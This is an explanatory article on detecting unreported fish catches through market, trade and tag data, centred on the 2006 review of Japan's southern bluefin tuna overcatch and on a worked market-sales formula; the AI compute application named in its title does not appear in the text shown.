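# Finding Unreported Fish Catches with Market, Trade and Vessel-Tracking Data, and Applying the Method to AI Compute

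## Why reported catches need an outside check

Catch reconciliation is a way of checking how much fish a fleet has caught. Someone outside the fleet estimates the catch from evidence that the fleet did not write up itself (wholesale sales, customs records, satellite images), subtracts the catch that the fleet or its government reported, and tries to explain the difference. This check is needed because the people who catch the fish supply most of the numbers that governments use to share out catch limits and biologists use to judge how many fish are left.

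### Who reports the catch

The first record is the logbook, in which a skipper notes the species, place and amount of each haul. The amount can be rough. *Catch and landings*, a page in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's handbook for statisticians, cautions that accuracy at sea depends on the weighing equipment aboard and the experience of whoever estimates the catch by eye.

The landing record, made at the port, gives the weight of what the crew unloads. This is often a product weight, because the crew has already gutted and trimmed the fish. A statistician then has to multiply it by a conversion factor to get the whole weight, which is the weight of the fish when caught.

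The flag state, the country whose flag the boat flies, then adds up its vessels' catches. Under FAO's *Nationality of catch and landings*, the catch belongs to the flag state, but a host country may claim it if a local company has chartered the foreign boat or runs it through a joint venture. The figures then go to FAO and the regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs), the treaty bodies through which states set catch limits for shared stocks. According to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Achievements of the Coordinating Working Party*, FAO sends national authorities a standard questionnaire on the regional bodies' behalf, and the authorities fill in the year's catch by species and area. The fish themselves are counted only on the boat and the quay, before these offices handle the figures.

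A quota gives people along this route a reason to prefer a smaller reported catch. A skipper must stop when his logged catch reaches the limit, so leaving fish out of the log lets him sell them and keep fishing. A port company that depends on the boats for business has little reason to record more than the skipper did. A flag state must stay within its national allocation, and if it admits to exceeding it, the other members may ask for the excess back. RFMOs and FAO have no quota of their own, but they depend on their members' cooperation, and a government under suspicion has a say in whether anyone checks.

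Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, call the skipper's incentive to underreport obvious. They were scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and wrote after a review of Japan's fish markets had found far more of this tuna than the official catches could account for. Australia fished the same stock and had pressed for the review, so it was not a neutral party, but that hardly affects the point about incentives. They also mention tax as a possible motive unrelated to quotas.

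A skipper can hide fish by leaving them out of the logbook, logging them as another species, or logging them as caught somewhere else. Polacheck and Davies think that for large quantities, logging the wrong species is safer than leaving fish out, because an inspector will notice a lot of unlogged fish in the hold sooner than a wrong species name. Southern bluefin and bigeye tuna are hard to tell apart once they have been gutted and frozen. If skippers logged southern bluefin as bigeye, the bigeye figures are wrong too, including the catch per unit effort (for example, fish per 1,000 hooks), which biologists use to infer whether a stock is growing or shrinking.

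Polacheck and Davies contrast this reliance on unchecked catch reports with drug trials, which are double-blind, and with companies, whose shareholders expect an independent audit. Fisheries scientists mostly accept the logbooks because they have almost no other data. But an assessment that uses only the official catch in effect assigns zero probability to any other catch.

### The gap

The comparison itself is one subtraction:

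Gap = independent estimate − reported catch

The reported catch and the outside estimate have to be in the same units and cover the same year, species and fleet. If any of these differ, subtracting one from the other can give a result that looks like unreported catch.

In an invented example, a fleet catches 1,150 tonnes of bluefin in year 1 and reports all of it, so the true gap is zero. Gutting and trimming reduce the fish to 1,000 tonnes of product (a conversion factor of 1.15). In each row below, the outsider makes only one mistake.

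| Mismatch | What the outsider does | Estimate (t) | Reported (t) | False gap (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts correctly | 1,150 | 1,150 | 0 |
| Units | Leaves the market weight as product weight | 1,000 | 1,150 | −150 |
| Year | Sets year 2's sales against year 2's catch of 750 t, although a quarter of each catch sells a year late | 850 | 750 | +100 |
| Species | Includes 200 t of bigeye sold as bluefin | 1,350 | 1,150 | +200 |
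| Fleet | Includes 300 t that a neighbour's boats caught | 1,450 | 1,150 | +300 |

(The year row is three-quarters of 750 plus a quarter of 1,150, which makes 850.)

A mismatch can also hide a real gap. Suppose the fleet caught 1,300 tonnes but reported only 1,150. An outsider who forgets the conversion finds about 1,130 tonnes on the market, subtracts the reported 1,150, and gets −20, so the 150 unreported tonnes go undetected.

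Clarke (2022), in *Verification of All Members' Catch*, reviewed the use of Japanese market data for the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), the RFMO for that species, and found most of these problems in practice. Since 2018, Japan's samplers at the Tokyo auctions had accidentally included fresh tuna, which Japanese boats do not supply, in a survey meant for frozen fish. This made the foreign share of the frozen wild tuna look like about a third when it was nearer a fifth or a quarter, and correcting it raised the estimate of Japanese-caught fish by roughly 500 tonnes. Clarke also calculated from catch documents for 2010 to 2020 that Japanese-caught fish took 151 days on average to get from capture to the date on the landing paperwork. A tuna caught in August can therefore easily appear in the next year's figures, even if nobody then holds it in cold storage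 for a better price.

In her best example, people had apparently entered frozen fish as fresh on the catch documents, which made about 4,700 tonnes of tuna look undocumented. For 2020, Japanese customs recorded 7,768 tonnes of frozen southern bluefin from Australia, while the CCSBT's catch documentation scheme (papers that follow the fish from capture to market) recorded 3,047 tonnes. For fresh fish, customs recorded 497 tonnes and the scheme recorded 5,159. The totals for frozen and fresh fish together almost agree, at 8,265 tonnes for customs and 8,206 for the scheme.

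Reported catches are also uncertain, even when everyone reports honestly. The CCSBT's secretariat matched about 62,000 individual tuna in market surveys to their tagging forms. For about 18% of them, the two weights differed by a fifth or more, although both were supposed to be for the same gutted product.

Official definitions of "catch" differ on whether to count discarded fish. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 216/2009* (2009) defines nominal catch as the live-weight equivalent of what vessels land or transfer at sea, excluding fish that the crew discards, eats or uses for bait. The current FAO handbook includes fish thrown back dead in nominal catch and calls the narrower quantity "nominal landings". A market estimate corresponds only to the narrower quantity, because discarded fish are not sold. Subtracting the wider figure from it would make the gap too small,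 and even a gap of zero would not show how many dead fish were discarded.

### Illegal, unreported, unregulated, and over quota

People in fisheries usually group illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing together as "IUU fishing". FAO's *International Plan of Action* (2001), a voluntary agreement among states, defines each term. Illegal fishing is fishing in a country's waters without its permission or against its laws, or fishing by vessels of a regional fisheries management organization's (RFMO's) member states against rules that bind those states. Unreported fishing is fishing that a vessel has failed to report, or has misreported, in breach of national law or an RFMO's procedures. Unregulated fishing is fishing in an RFMO's area, against its measures, by vessels without nationality or from states outside the RFMO. It also includes fishing where no rules exist, if it is inconsistent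 with a state's general duty to conserve marine life. Under the plan's definition, some unregulated fishing breaks no law.

Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing overlap a good deal. MRAG's *Review of Impacts of Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing on Developing Countries* (2005), which the London consultancy wrote for the British government, counts an activity as IUU if it meets any one of the three definitions. An unlicensed poacher is fishing illegally and almost certainly reporting nothing, while a licensed boat that uses forbidden gear may log every fish. The same act on the high seas can be illegal for a vessel from an RFMO member state and only unregulated for one from a non-member. Where no RFMO has reporting rules, MRAG notes, the only duty is a general one to report to the flag state.

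FAO's definition of "unreported" is too narrow for the subtraction because it requires a breach of some rule, and total market sales don't show whether a rule was broken. It is more useful to count all catch missing from the official figures, whether or not it was illegal. MRAG's reasoning supports this, since the damage to the stock is the same either way.

Overcatch differs from unreported catch. It is the catch above the quota that a country or vessel was allotted. With a quota of 1,000 tonnes, a fleet that catches 1,150 and reports 1,150 has an overcatch of 150 and no gap. A fleet that catches 900 and reports 700 has 200 tonnes of unreported catch but has stayed within its quota. A fleet that catches 1,300 and reports 1,000 has 300 tonnes of each, which is the pattern to expect when the quota is the motive for underreporting. Telling the second fleet from the third requires the quota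 as well as the gap.

### Where to measure

Between the sea and a plate, fish pass through a chain of places where somebody could count them:

boat → port → border → wholesale market → shop

An outsider choosing where to measure has to trade ease of access against how well the sample represents the whole catch. Anyone can walk into a shop, but you can learn little about a fleet from a few shops. Large warehouses hold a fair sample but are usually closed to visitors. Clarke's rule is to measure as far "upstream", toward the boat, as access allows.

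An observer can see everything on a boat, including discards, but only if the boat carries one. Polacheck and Davies cite the Antarctic toothfish fishery as a rare case of observers on every legal vessel. Those observers could not count the fish caught by unlicensed boats, and MRAG estimates that the illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) toothfish catch there was 33,000 tonnes in 1997 and 2,600 tonnes in 2004.

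Fish come ashore at the port in bulk, before dealers have cut them up or mixed them with anyone else's, but access is difficult. Clarke asked for Japan's landings data and did not receive them. The only public landings figures she could find for southern bluefin came from one port, Yaizu, where 1,831 tonnes were landed in 2020. That is about 31% of the catch Japan reported, though some of it may have come from foreign boats.

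Checking catches at the border is a compromise, and Clarke thinks this helps to explain why most catch certification schemes operate there. Coverage is wide because customs officers already record what crosses. But fish that a country's own boats land at home never cross a border, and a customs code may give the wrong species.

Wholesale markets publish statistics, and surveyors can inspect fish at auctions. But by then, fish caught by several fleets over several years are mixed together, some fish have gone straight to supermarket chains, and dealers may have sold others more than once. Japan's surveyors also read tags at only one or two of the twenty or more auctions held in Tokyo each month.

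Each of these complications needs a correction, and the errors in the corrections multiply. If an estimate uses three multipliers, each accurate to within 10%, it could be as high as 1.33 times the truth (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1) or as low as 0.73 times (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A fleet would have to hide about a quarter of its catch before such an estimate could reliably reveal it. A count at the quay might need only the multiplier for gutting.

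The advice to measure catch upstream holds only where somebody independent does the counting, because the people who keep the earliest written record, the logbook, have a motive to underreport. In 2006 the reviewers of Japan's tuna trade judged that they lacked an independent count. Inspectors checked only 20% of southern bluefin landings, and the trade documents of the time left out domestic landings, so the reviewers built a formula to estimate catch from auction sales. Clarke argues that port inspection has since improved enough to make ports the better place to measure, helped by a treaty on port controls that took effect in 2016. She notes, however, that tuna that crews land in a third country and pack into containers may reach Japan without a landing inspection.

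FAO's plan of action asked states to monitor fishing "from its commencement, through the point of landing, to final destination". Few outsiders can do all of that, so they have relied on four kinds of evidence. Sales data give the weight of fish sold through wholesale markets, from which analysts estimate the catch. Trade records, meaning customs entries and catch documents, show how much of a species entered the countries that buy it. Reconstruction uses scattered local sources to estimate a country's whole catch, including fishing that official statistics never covered. Vessel tracking uses satellites to pick up the identity and position signals that ships broadcast, from which analysts estimate fishing time and multiply it by a typical catch rate.

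## How Japan's southern bluefin tuna overcatch was found

Southern bluefin tuna is a large, long-lived fish that lives in the cooler seas of the southern hemisphere. Japan buys most of the world's catch and eats it as sashimi, so sales at Japanese wholesale markets give a rough indication of the total catch. By the late 1990s, some scientists suspected that these markets were selling more southern bluefin than the combined quotas allowed. The countries that fish for it did not agree to an independent check until October 2005, and they kept the report confidential.

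### The first suspicions

Commercial fleets have caught southern bluefin since the 1950s. Part of Australia's fishery for young fish near the surface collapsed in the late 1970s, and tagging studies in the 1980s showed that boats were still taking a very high share of the juveniles. Australia, Japan and New Zealand responded by informally setting a total allowable catch in 1985 and splitting it into national quotas. They formally established the CCSBT in 1993.

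The early limits mostly affected Australia. Japan's boats fish with longlines, each carrying thousands of baited hooks, and Japan reported that before 1989 this fleet could not catch its full quota. The three countries cut the total quota by about half for the 1989 season. Polacheck and Davies treat this cut as the point when the quota became low enough to stop Japanese boats from fishing. The national limits then stayed almost unchanged until 2007, with Japan's at 6,065 tonnes.

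Complaints about unreported catches began in the early 1990s, mostly about boats from countries outside the arrangement. But in 1991 Polacheck and others warned that a tight quota also gives member countries' skippers an incentive to hide or discard fish.

The first direct evidence came from a surveillance flight in December 1996, which found at least 50 longliners fishing a prime tuna ground that the Japanese government had closed. The observers identified 40 of the boats as Japanese and several as Korean, and could not identify the rest. The 40 Japanese boats were the important finding, because a Japanese closure would not have bound Korean boats and South Korea was not yet a member of the CCSBT.

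The flight showed that dozens of Japanese skippers were ignoring a closure, and closing grounds was one of the main ways Japan kept its fleet within the quota. The flight covered only one area on one day, so it could not be used to estimate the catch in tonnes. Japan added some regulations afterwards, but according to Polacheck and Davies, the CCSBT itself took no substantive steps to improve monitoring or to find an independent way of checking catches.

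Its Scientific Committee agreed that the true catch was a major uncertainty. Some scientists then ran their stock models with more catch than countries had reported, while others used only the official figures. Nobody had the data to determine how much to add, and the committee never agreed on a scenario. This was one of the disputes that kept it from agreeing on the state of the stock through the late 1990s.

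### Two analyses of the market

The auctions were the obvious place to measure the catch. The Scientific Committee encouraged anyone who thought that sales exceeded the quotas to submit a proper analysis. It received one, but the analysis was soon withdrawn because of doubts about the market statistics and how to interpret them.

Those doubts were reasonable. Repeat sales and direct sales to supermarkets complicate any wholesale figure, and these auctions also mixed Japanese-caught fish with fish from Korean and Taiwanese boats and Australian farms.

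The members also could not agree on a total catch in 1998 and 1999, and Japan caught more than its last agreed quota under what it called an experimental fishing programme. Serdy (2016) recounts that Japan went ahead alone after it failed to persuade Australia and New Zealand that a joint programme would be useful. Those two countries brought a case arguing that Japan had breached its duty to cooperate. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered provisional measures, which a separate arbitral tribunal revoked in August 2000.

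Japan reported catches of about 7,500 tonnes in each of those two years. These were overcatches but not gaps, because Japan declared the fish.

In 2005 Australia used market data again. Its tuna industry had collected new documents and analyses, and the government then did its own analysis, which it first presented to the Scientific Committee. Japan objected that it had received the analysis only seven working days before the scientists met. The committee used the analysis to support its conclusions, but the members did not agree to make it a formal meeting document.

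Australia then brought a revised version to the October meeting of the full commission. This paper to the CCSBT (2005) compares the frozen southern bluefin that should have been on the Japanese market in 2004 with the amount dealers appeared to sell. Japan's declared catch plus imports came to 13,367 tonnes in market weight, while estimated sales came to 20,929 tonnes. Converted to whole weight, the excess was 8,696 tonnes, more than Japan's entire quota.

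The result depended heavily on the share of frozen wild fish sold at auction, which the Australians could learn only from people in the trade. They assumed 75%, the highest estimate they had heard. If the share was only 50%, the excess for 2004 would rise to 16,813 tonnes. However, the Australians added up sales at seven markets without allowing for double counting, which could have made the excess look larger than it was.

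They also argued that the stock should have recovered after the cuts of 1989 but had not, so perhaps the cuts had never really happened. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a stock can fail to recover for other reasons, such as several years in which few young fish survive.

Australia wrote in the paper that it blamed nobody, but it pointed out that the extra fish had come from longliners, while its own industry uses nets. Japan evidently took this as an accusation, because by October Australia was complaining that it had been accused of exceeding its own quota. Australia offered to let outside scientists examine its tuna farms at Port Lincoln, in South Australia, as part of a broader review.

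Scientists had reported that the spawning stock was declining, but, according to Japan for Sustainability's *No Agreement Reached on Southern Bluefin Tuna Catch Reduction* (2006), the members failed to agree at the October meeting on a proposed catch cut of about 30%. They decided that the 2006 catch should not exceed the previous level of 14,080 tonnes, and agreed to two independent reviews, one of Japan's market data and one of Australia's farms.

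### The joint review

Australia and Japan ran the market review together. They asked a panel of independent experts to determine whether there had been unreported catches relative to the total allowable catch and, if so, over what period and from what source. The panel's report, cited as Lou and colleagues (2006), went to a special meeting in Canberra in July 2006. The commission had not budgeted for the meeting, and the CCSBT secretariat named it in a paper as the main reason for a deficit of about $53,500 that year.

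The panel's answer to the first question was yes. Polacheck and Davies report two totals, which they took from the published reports of the commission's scientists:

- From 1985 to 2005, sales of longline-caught fish exceeded what the reported catches could explain by about 178,000 tonnes.
- From 1994 to 2005, the years after the CCSBT was set up, sales pointed to catches about 133,000 tonnes above the national allocations.

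The 178,000-tonne gap is measured against reported catch and the 133,000-tonne overcatch against quotas, so subtracting one from the other does not give the unreported catch for 1985 to 1993. The overcatch averaged about 11,000 tonnes a year, when Japan's whole quota was 6,065 tonnes.

The experts disagreed on some details of the calculation, partly because it depends on quantities that are hard to observe, such as the share of tuna that dealers sell without an auction. They therefore gave the commission two sets of estimates, Case 1 and Case 2. Polacheck and Davies give one figure for each total without saying which case it comes from, so their figures are best treated as approximate. They say the discrepancy is very large in both cases.

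The timing of the unreported catch gives some support to the panel's estimates. When the commission's scientists assigned those estimates to the years in which the fish were caught, they found almost no unreported catch before the quota began to limit fishing. For 1984 to 1988 it was either −3% or 7% of Japan's reported catch, depending on the case. From 1990 it was more than 100% overall, and more than 200% in some years, in both cases. If the method had inflated every year's sales by the same proportion, it should have produced a large unreported catch in the 1980s too.

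This test is weaker than it looks, because the estimates before 2000 rest on assumptions backed by little direct data. Polacheck and Davies single out the assumed share of fish that bypassed the auctions. If the true share was higher than the panel assumed, the market figures would imply substantial unreported catches for most of the 1980s too, when the quota gave skippers no reason to hide fish.

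According to Polacheck (2012), *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna*, the CCSBT concluded from the review that longliners had taken "very substantial and continuous unreported catches" since at least the early 1990s. The panel did not settle which fleets were responsible, and this remained uncertain, although the commission's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners took a significant proportion of the unreported catch.

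### What stayed confidential

Polacheck and Davies say the panel's report was kept secret because the CCSBT's rules of procedure made it confidential. The diving magazine X-Ray Mag, in *Japanese Tuna Scandal Deepens*, claims instead that the Japanese government vetoed its release. Both accounts could be true if the rules let any member block publication, but the magazine is a weak source for what happened inside the commission. In August 2006 the New Zealand government said, in a statement carried by Scoop as *New Zealand deeply concerned about bluefin tuna*, that details of both reviews would remain confidential while they were under consideration, which implied that the secrecy might be temporary.

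The commission does not seem to have published either report since. CCSBT's *List of Documents* (2006) for the Canberra meeting lists the summary and full report of the market review as papers 08 and 11, and those of the farm review as 09 and 12. In December 2025, the online list for the same meeting, CCSBT's *Special Meeting of the Commission* (2006), still lacked all four. It did include paper 13, which discusses how to fit the "revised estimates of catch" from the reports into the commission's model of the stock.

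The secrecy also affected the official statistics. At least two years after the review, the CCSBT secretariat recommended leaving the estimates of past unreported catch out of its global catch table because they were still confidential. It proposed instead adding a note that catches "may have been substantially under-reported over the past 10-20 years". The table would keep the old reported figures, with no estimate of how much might be missing.

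### Admission, estimate and allegation

People often run together three claims about Japan's overcatch, although they came from different people and cover different periods.

Japan itself admitted to an overcatch in one season, 2005. In CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2005 Fishing Season* (2006), the Japanese government reported that its fleet caught 7,855 tonnes of southern bluefin tuna (SBT), 1,790 tonnes above its quota of 6,065, but did not explain how it had found the excess. The same paper gives Japan's catches for 2000 to 2004 as between 5,770 and 6,647 tonnes, close to the limit every year.

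According to those figures, Japan deducted small overcatches in full from later limits. Its fleet exceeded the limit by 226 tonnes in 2001 and 127 tonnes in 2002, and the government cut the limits for 2003 and 2004 by the same amounts, respectively. If the panel was even roughly right, and Japanese boats caught much of the fish, these corrections were tiny compared with the unreported catch in the same years.

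The most dramatic claim came from Richard McLoughlin, head of the Australian Fisheries Management Authority, at a university seminar in Canberra. A recording went online while the review was still confidential. United Press International's *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006) reported his allegation that Japanese fishers and suppliers from other countries had caught up to three times Japan's quota each year for 20 years. He also said the Japanese had "stolen $2 billion worth of fish from the international community".

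| Claim | Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's admission | 2005 season | 1,790 t above its quota | 1,790 t |
| Panel, against reported catch | 1985–2005 | about 178,000 t | about 8,500 t |
| Panel, against national allocations | 1994–2005 | about 133,000 t | about 11,100 t |
| McLoughlin's allegation | 20 years | up to three times Japan's quota | up to about 12,100 t above quota |

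(The yearly averages are simple division. McLoughlin's is three times 6,065 minus the quota itself.)

McLoughlin's "up to three times" fits the worst years in the panel's estimates, when unreported catch was more than double the reported catch. His "each year for the past 20 years" conflicts with the panel's finding of little or no gap before 1989. He also attributed the whole amount to Japan, although the panel had left open who caught the fish. Even UPI's paraphrase includes suppliers from other countries.

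New Zealand's fisheries minister, Jim Anderton, told the NZ Herald that the figures still needed confirming, but that the Japanese overcatch appeared to be "very, very significant". He also said, "They are selling fish they have theoretically not caught".

Japan's government did not endorse the panel's totals in its paper for the commission. But in July 2007, a representative of the Japan Tuna and Bonito Fisheries Cooperative Union acknowledged the unreported catches in an interview with the Japanese newspaper *Suisan Keizai*. Polacheck and Davies count this and the government's admission for 2005 as support for the assumption that Japanese boats had caught much of the missing fish.

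### The review of Australia's farms

Australia's catch was hard to verify for a different reason. Its boats net young tuna, tow them toward the coast and put them in floating cages, where farmers fatten them for several months before selling them to Japan. The quota applies to the weight of the fish at capture, but they are much heavier when farmers sell them.

Japanese customs recorded about 9,750 tonnes of southern bluefin from Australia in 2004, in product weight, while Australia had reported a catch of 5,062 tonnes. The fish could have roughly doubled in weight in the cages, Australia could have caught more than it reported, or the difference could be a mix of the two. Import figures alone can't show which, so a reviewer also needs to know what the fish weighed when they went into the cages.

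Four scientists examined the farms in *Independent Review of Australian Southern Bluefin Tuna Farming Operations Anomalies* (Battaglene, Fushimi and colleagues, 2006), which became confidential along with the market review. Anderton told the NZ Herald that he understood Australia had also breached its quota, "but not by a huge amount". A later scientific paper for the CCSBT (2009) refers to unreported catch "identified by" both reviews, so at least some of the commission's scientists thought the farm review had found some. The secretariat's unpublished estimates also included a separate scenario for surface fisheries, the kind of fishing that supplies the farms.

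The public record does not show how much the farm review found, so outsiders cannot judge whether the quota decision that followed was lenient on Australia.

### The quota cut and Japan's new rules

The commission met in Miyazaki, Japan, from 10 to 13 October 2006. The Japan Times Weekly's *Tuna conservation commission meets* noted that Japan and Australia had each been criticising the other for exceeding the agreed limits. Only Japan lost quota. The CCSBT's allocation table lists Japan's nominal catch as 6,065 tonnes and its binding limit as 3,000 tonnes for 2007 to 2011. Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes for 2007 to 2009, and New Zealand kept its 420 tonnes.

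Korea and Taiwan each kept a formal quota of 1,140 tonnes, but the CCSBT records that they committed to keeping their actual catch below 1,000 tonnes for at least three years. The members expected this to bring the total actual catch below 11,530 tonnes.

According to The Japan Times Weekly's *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006), Japan accepted the cut after admitting overfishing at the meeting. Some participants saw the cut as partly a punishment. Over five years Japan gave up 15,325 tonnes, more than eight times the excess it had admitted but about a ninth of the 133,000 tonnes in the panel's estimate. The size of the cut therefore seems to have been negotiated rather than set to repay the overcatch.

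Japan had already begun to change its fleet controls in 2005, when it limited the number of boats on each of three grounds and closed each ground during the season. Boats had to report their catches every ten days, and the government sent patrol vessels, but observers sailed on only about a tenth of the boats and saw 4% of the fleet's reported southern bluefin catch.

New regulations took effect on 1 April 2006, before the panel's report reached the commission:

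- Each boat has its own quota. The government initially gave one to 142 boats.
- Fishermen must attach a tag to every southern bluefin, with a serial number and the boat's call sign.
- Boats may land southern bluefin at only eight ports, where officials from the Fisheries Agency inspect every landing.
- Companies that knowingly buy, sell or process illegal fish commit a crime. The penalties are up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 yen, or both.
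- A fisherman who commits a serious offence loses his southern bluefin quota for the next five years.

The fine was only about $4,500 at the time, so losing quota was probably the stronger threat. The 2006 limit averaged about 32 tonnes for each of the 142 boats that shared it.

Tags make it harder to leave southern bluefin out of the logbook, because an untagged one is suspect wherever it turns up. They help less when a crew logs southern bluefin as bigeye. The port rule also applies only to southern bluefin, so a boat that declared only bigeye could presumably still land its catch at other ports.

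Japan set a voluntary limit of 4,523 tonnes for the 2006 season, and CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* reports a catch of 3,693 tonnes by 133 boats. The new rules covered only Japan's fleet. X-Ray Mag reported that the commission's members made very little progress on a documentation scheme that would follow every country's fish to market, and could not agree on satellite tracking for all southern bluefin boats. Until they did, the market remained the main check on other countries' catches. According to a 2022 study for the CCSBT, members based much of their later market analysis on the 2006 panel's findings.

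## Calculating a catch from market sales

Tokyo's wholesale markets publish how much frozen southern bluefin they sell each year. To calculate the Japanese boats' catch from that figure, an analyst needs about ten more numbers, and the 2006 panel had to settle most of them by judgement. The panel's report is confidential, but its method is public. *Japanese market update 2009* (Phillips and Begg, 2009) applies the panel's method and values to sales from 2006 to 2008, showing every step and citing the page of the panel's report for most of the values. Phillips and Begg worked for the Australian government, but readers can check their arithmetic. Clarke traced where the panel's numbers had come from.

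### The formula

Japanese government scientists first condensed the panel's method into a single formula in 2010. With slightly simplified notation, it is:

M = [((To + Ya) ÷ p − F − D − I + S) ÷ r + E] × c

M is the total weight of Japanese-caught fish sold in a given year, in Japan or abroad, including fish caught by Japanese boats in joint ventures with New Zealand companies. M differs from that year's catch because traders sell much of the fish a year or more after it is caught.

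| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 2006 | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| To | Frozen fish sold at Tokyo's wholesale markets, whoever caught it | 6,722 t | Published market statistics |
| Ya | The same for the market at Yaizu, a fishing port southwest of Tokyo | 756 t | Published market statistics |
| p | Share of all wholesale-market sales that Tokyo and Yaizu handle | 0.7896 | Panel's compilation for 14 markets, with gaps filled by interviews and assumptions |
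| F | Farmed fish | 6.48% of Tokyo's sales, none of Yaizu's | Panel's judgement |
| D | Fish that the statistics count more than once | Case 1: 6.7% of Tokyo's sales, 64.5% of Yaizu's. Case 2: 1.8% and 17% | Panel's judgement, on which its members disagreed |
| I | Wild fish that foreign boats caught | 5% of what remains after removing F and D | Panel's judgement, apparently from interviews with Tokyo market officials |
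| S | Fresh fish that Tokyo recorded as domestic | 15.5 t | Published market statistics |
| r | Share of Japanese-caught fish that passes through the wholesale markets | 0.85 | Panel's judgement |
| E | Exports of Japanese-caught fish | 78 t in whole weight | Customs statistics |
| c | Conversion factor from market weight to whole weight | 1.15 | Fixed value that Japan prefers |

The formula starts with Tokyo and Yaizu because they sell most of the fish and publish their figures. Yaizu publishes two figures, one for fish that boats land there and one for fish that trucks bring to the market from cold stores. The panel used only the second, because fish from the boats go straight into a cold store and have not been sold yet. Clarke watched a landing and an auction at Yaizu in 2022 and concluded that the panel was right.

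Dividing by p accounts for sales at other wholesale markets. If Tokyo and Yaizu sell 79 of every 100 tonnes, dividing their sales by 0.79 gives the full 100. The panel compared sales at Tokyo, Yaizu and 12 other markets from 1985 to 2005. The share sold at Tokyo and Yaizu ranged from 72% to 79%, and the panel used only the 2005 figure. It also listed 15 more markets that might handle southern bluefin but keep no statistics on it. The estimate misses any fish sold there unless the allowance for off-market sales happens to cover it.

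The value of p is hard to check for 2006. It implies that the other 12 markets sold nearly 2,000 tonnes of frozen fish that year. Phillips and Begg had figures for only five of them, which sold about 520 tonnes, so the remaining seven would have had to sell almost 1,500 tonnes. Four of those seven did not separate southern bluefin from the northern species, and the other three had no usable figures.

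The formula then subtracts the fish in these markets that Japanese boats did not catch, which are frozen farmed fish from Australia and frozen wild fish from foreign boats such as Korean and Taiwanese longliners.

Market sales can also double-count Japanese fish. A wholesaler may sell a whole tuna, and a processor may later sell the cut pieces through the market. Or a buyer may buy a tuna in Yaizu and resell it in Tokyo, so that both markets record it.

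Dividing by r accounts for tuna that fishing companies and traders sell directly to retailers and other buyers, and adding E accounts for exports, since the wholesale markets record neither. Multiplying by c converts the total to whole weight. If the export figures are already in whole weight, an analyst has to add them after this multiplication to avoid converting them twice.

The formula adds fresh fish, S, because Tokyo's statistics record some fresh southern bluefin as domestic, although Japan's boats produce only frozen fish. Japan dropped the term from 2014. Phillips and Begg subtract S without explaining why. The change of sign alters their estimate of the 2006 catch by about 4 tonnes.

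### Sales in 2006

Phillips and Begg made the deductions for each market separately and scaled up afterwards. This is their calculation for double-counting case 1, in tonnes of market weight:

| Step | Tokyo | Yaizu |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen fish sold | 6,722 | 756 |
| Remove farmed fish | −436 | 0 |
| Remove double-counted fish | −450 | −488 |
| Remove imported wild fish | −292 | −13 |
| Remove fresh fish | −15.5 | 0 |
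| Japanese-caught fish sold in the market | 5,529 | 255 |
| Add off-market sales | +976 | +45 |
| Japanese-caught fish, in and off market | 6,505 | 300 |

The off-market line is the amount of fish sold in the market, divided by 0.85 and multiplied by 0.15. For Tokyo, this is 5,529 ÷ 0.85 × 0.15 = 976.

The remaining steps treat the two markets together:

- 6,505 + 300 = 6,805 tonnes from Tokyo and Yaizu
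- 6,805 ÷ 0.7896 = 8,618 tonnes from all 14 markets and the off-market trade
- 8,618 × 1.15 = 9,910 tonnes in whole weight
- 9,910 + 78 = 9,988 tonnes with exports

The order of the steps makes little difference. With the same inputs, and 11.82% of all sales as the overall share of double counting in case 1, the one-line formula gives about 10,044 tonnes, 56 more than the step-by-step figure.

### From the year of sale to the year of catch

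Japan and its joint ventures reported a catch of 4,312 tonnes for 2006. That is 5,676 tonnes less than 9,988, but the two figures describe mostly different fish, because most of the fish sold in Tokyo in 2006 had been caught in earlier years.

Itoh, Sakai and colleagues (2008) measured the delay between catch and sale in *Report of the time lag of southern bluefin tuna*. They visited Tsukiji, then Tokyo's main fish market, once a month from October 2007 to August 2008 and read the tags on 829 Japanese-caught fish. Of these, 7% had been caught in the year they were sold, 86% the year before, and 7% two years before.

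These percentages describe the fish on sale in one year, so finding the catch of one year means collecting its fish from three years of sales:

Catch in year t = 7% of sales in year t + 86% of sales in year t+1 + 7% of sales in year t+2

(The subscripts in Clarke's version of this equation run backwards, so that a year's catch comes from the sales of earlier years. Her explanation in words has it the right way round.)

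Phillips and Begg therefore repeated the whole calculation for the sales of 2007 and 2008. Tokyo sold 4,543 tonnes of frozen fish in 2007 and Yaizu 575, and the same corrections turn these into 6,782 tonnes of Japanese-caught fish in whole weight. For 2008 the result is 5,970 tonnes. The 2006 catch is then:

| Year of sale | Japanese-caught fish sold (t) | Share caught in 2006 | Caught in 2006 (t) |
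|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9,988 | 7% | 699 |
| 2007 | 6,782 | 86% | 5,833 |
| 2008 | 5,970 | 7% | 418 |
| Total | | | 6,950 |

Subtracting the reported 4,312 tonnes leaves a gap of 2,638 tonnes, or 61% of the reported catch. The reported figure is higher than the 3,693 tonnes that Japan gave for its 2006 fishing season, probably in part because it includes the joint-venture boats. The market estimate also includes fish from those boats, so the larger figure is the right one to subtract.

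About 84% of the estimated 2006 catch comes from 2007 sales. Of the 9,988 tonnes sold in 2006, only 699 count toward the 2006 catch, and 8,590 belong to the 2005 catch. The result therefore depends heavily on the lag between catch and sale. Sales fell by about a third between 2006 and 2007, so moving even a modest share of the 2006 catch from one year's sales to the other changes the gap.

Before the tag survey, analysts used a simpler split. Clarke describes it as 70% of the fish sold each year coming from the previous year's catch and 30% from the current year's. With those shares, the estimated 2006 catch would be 7,744 tonnes and the gap 3,432 tonnes. Polacheck and Davies say each catch was sold over the following two years. If they mean 70% in the first year and 30% in the second, the gap is 2,226 tonnes. So the choice of lag can change the gap by about 1,200 tonnes with the same sales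 data.

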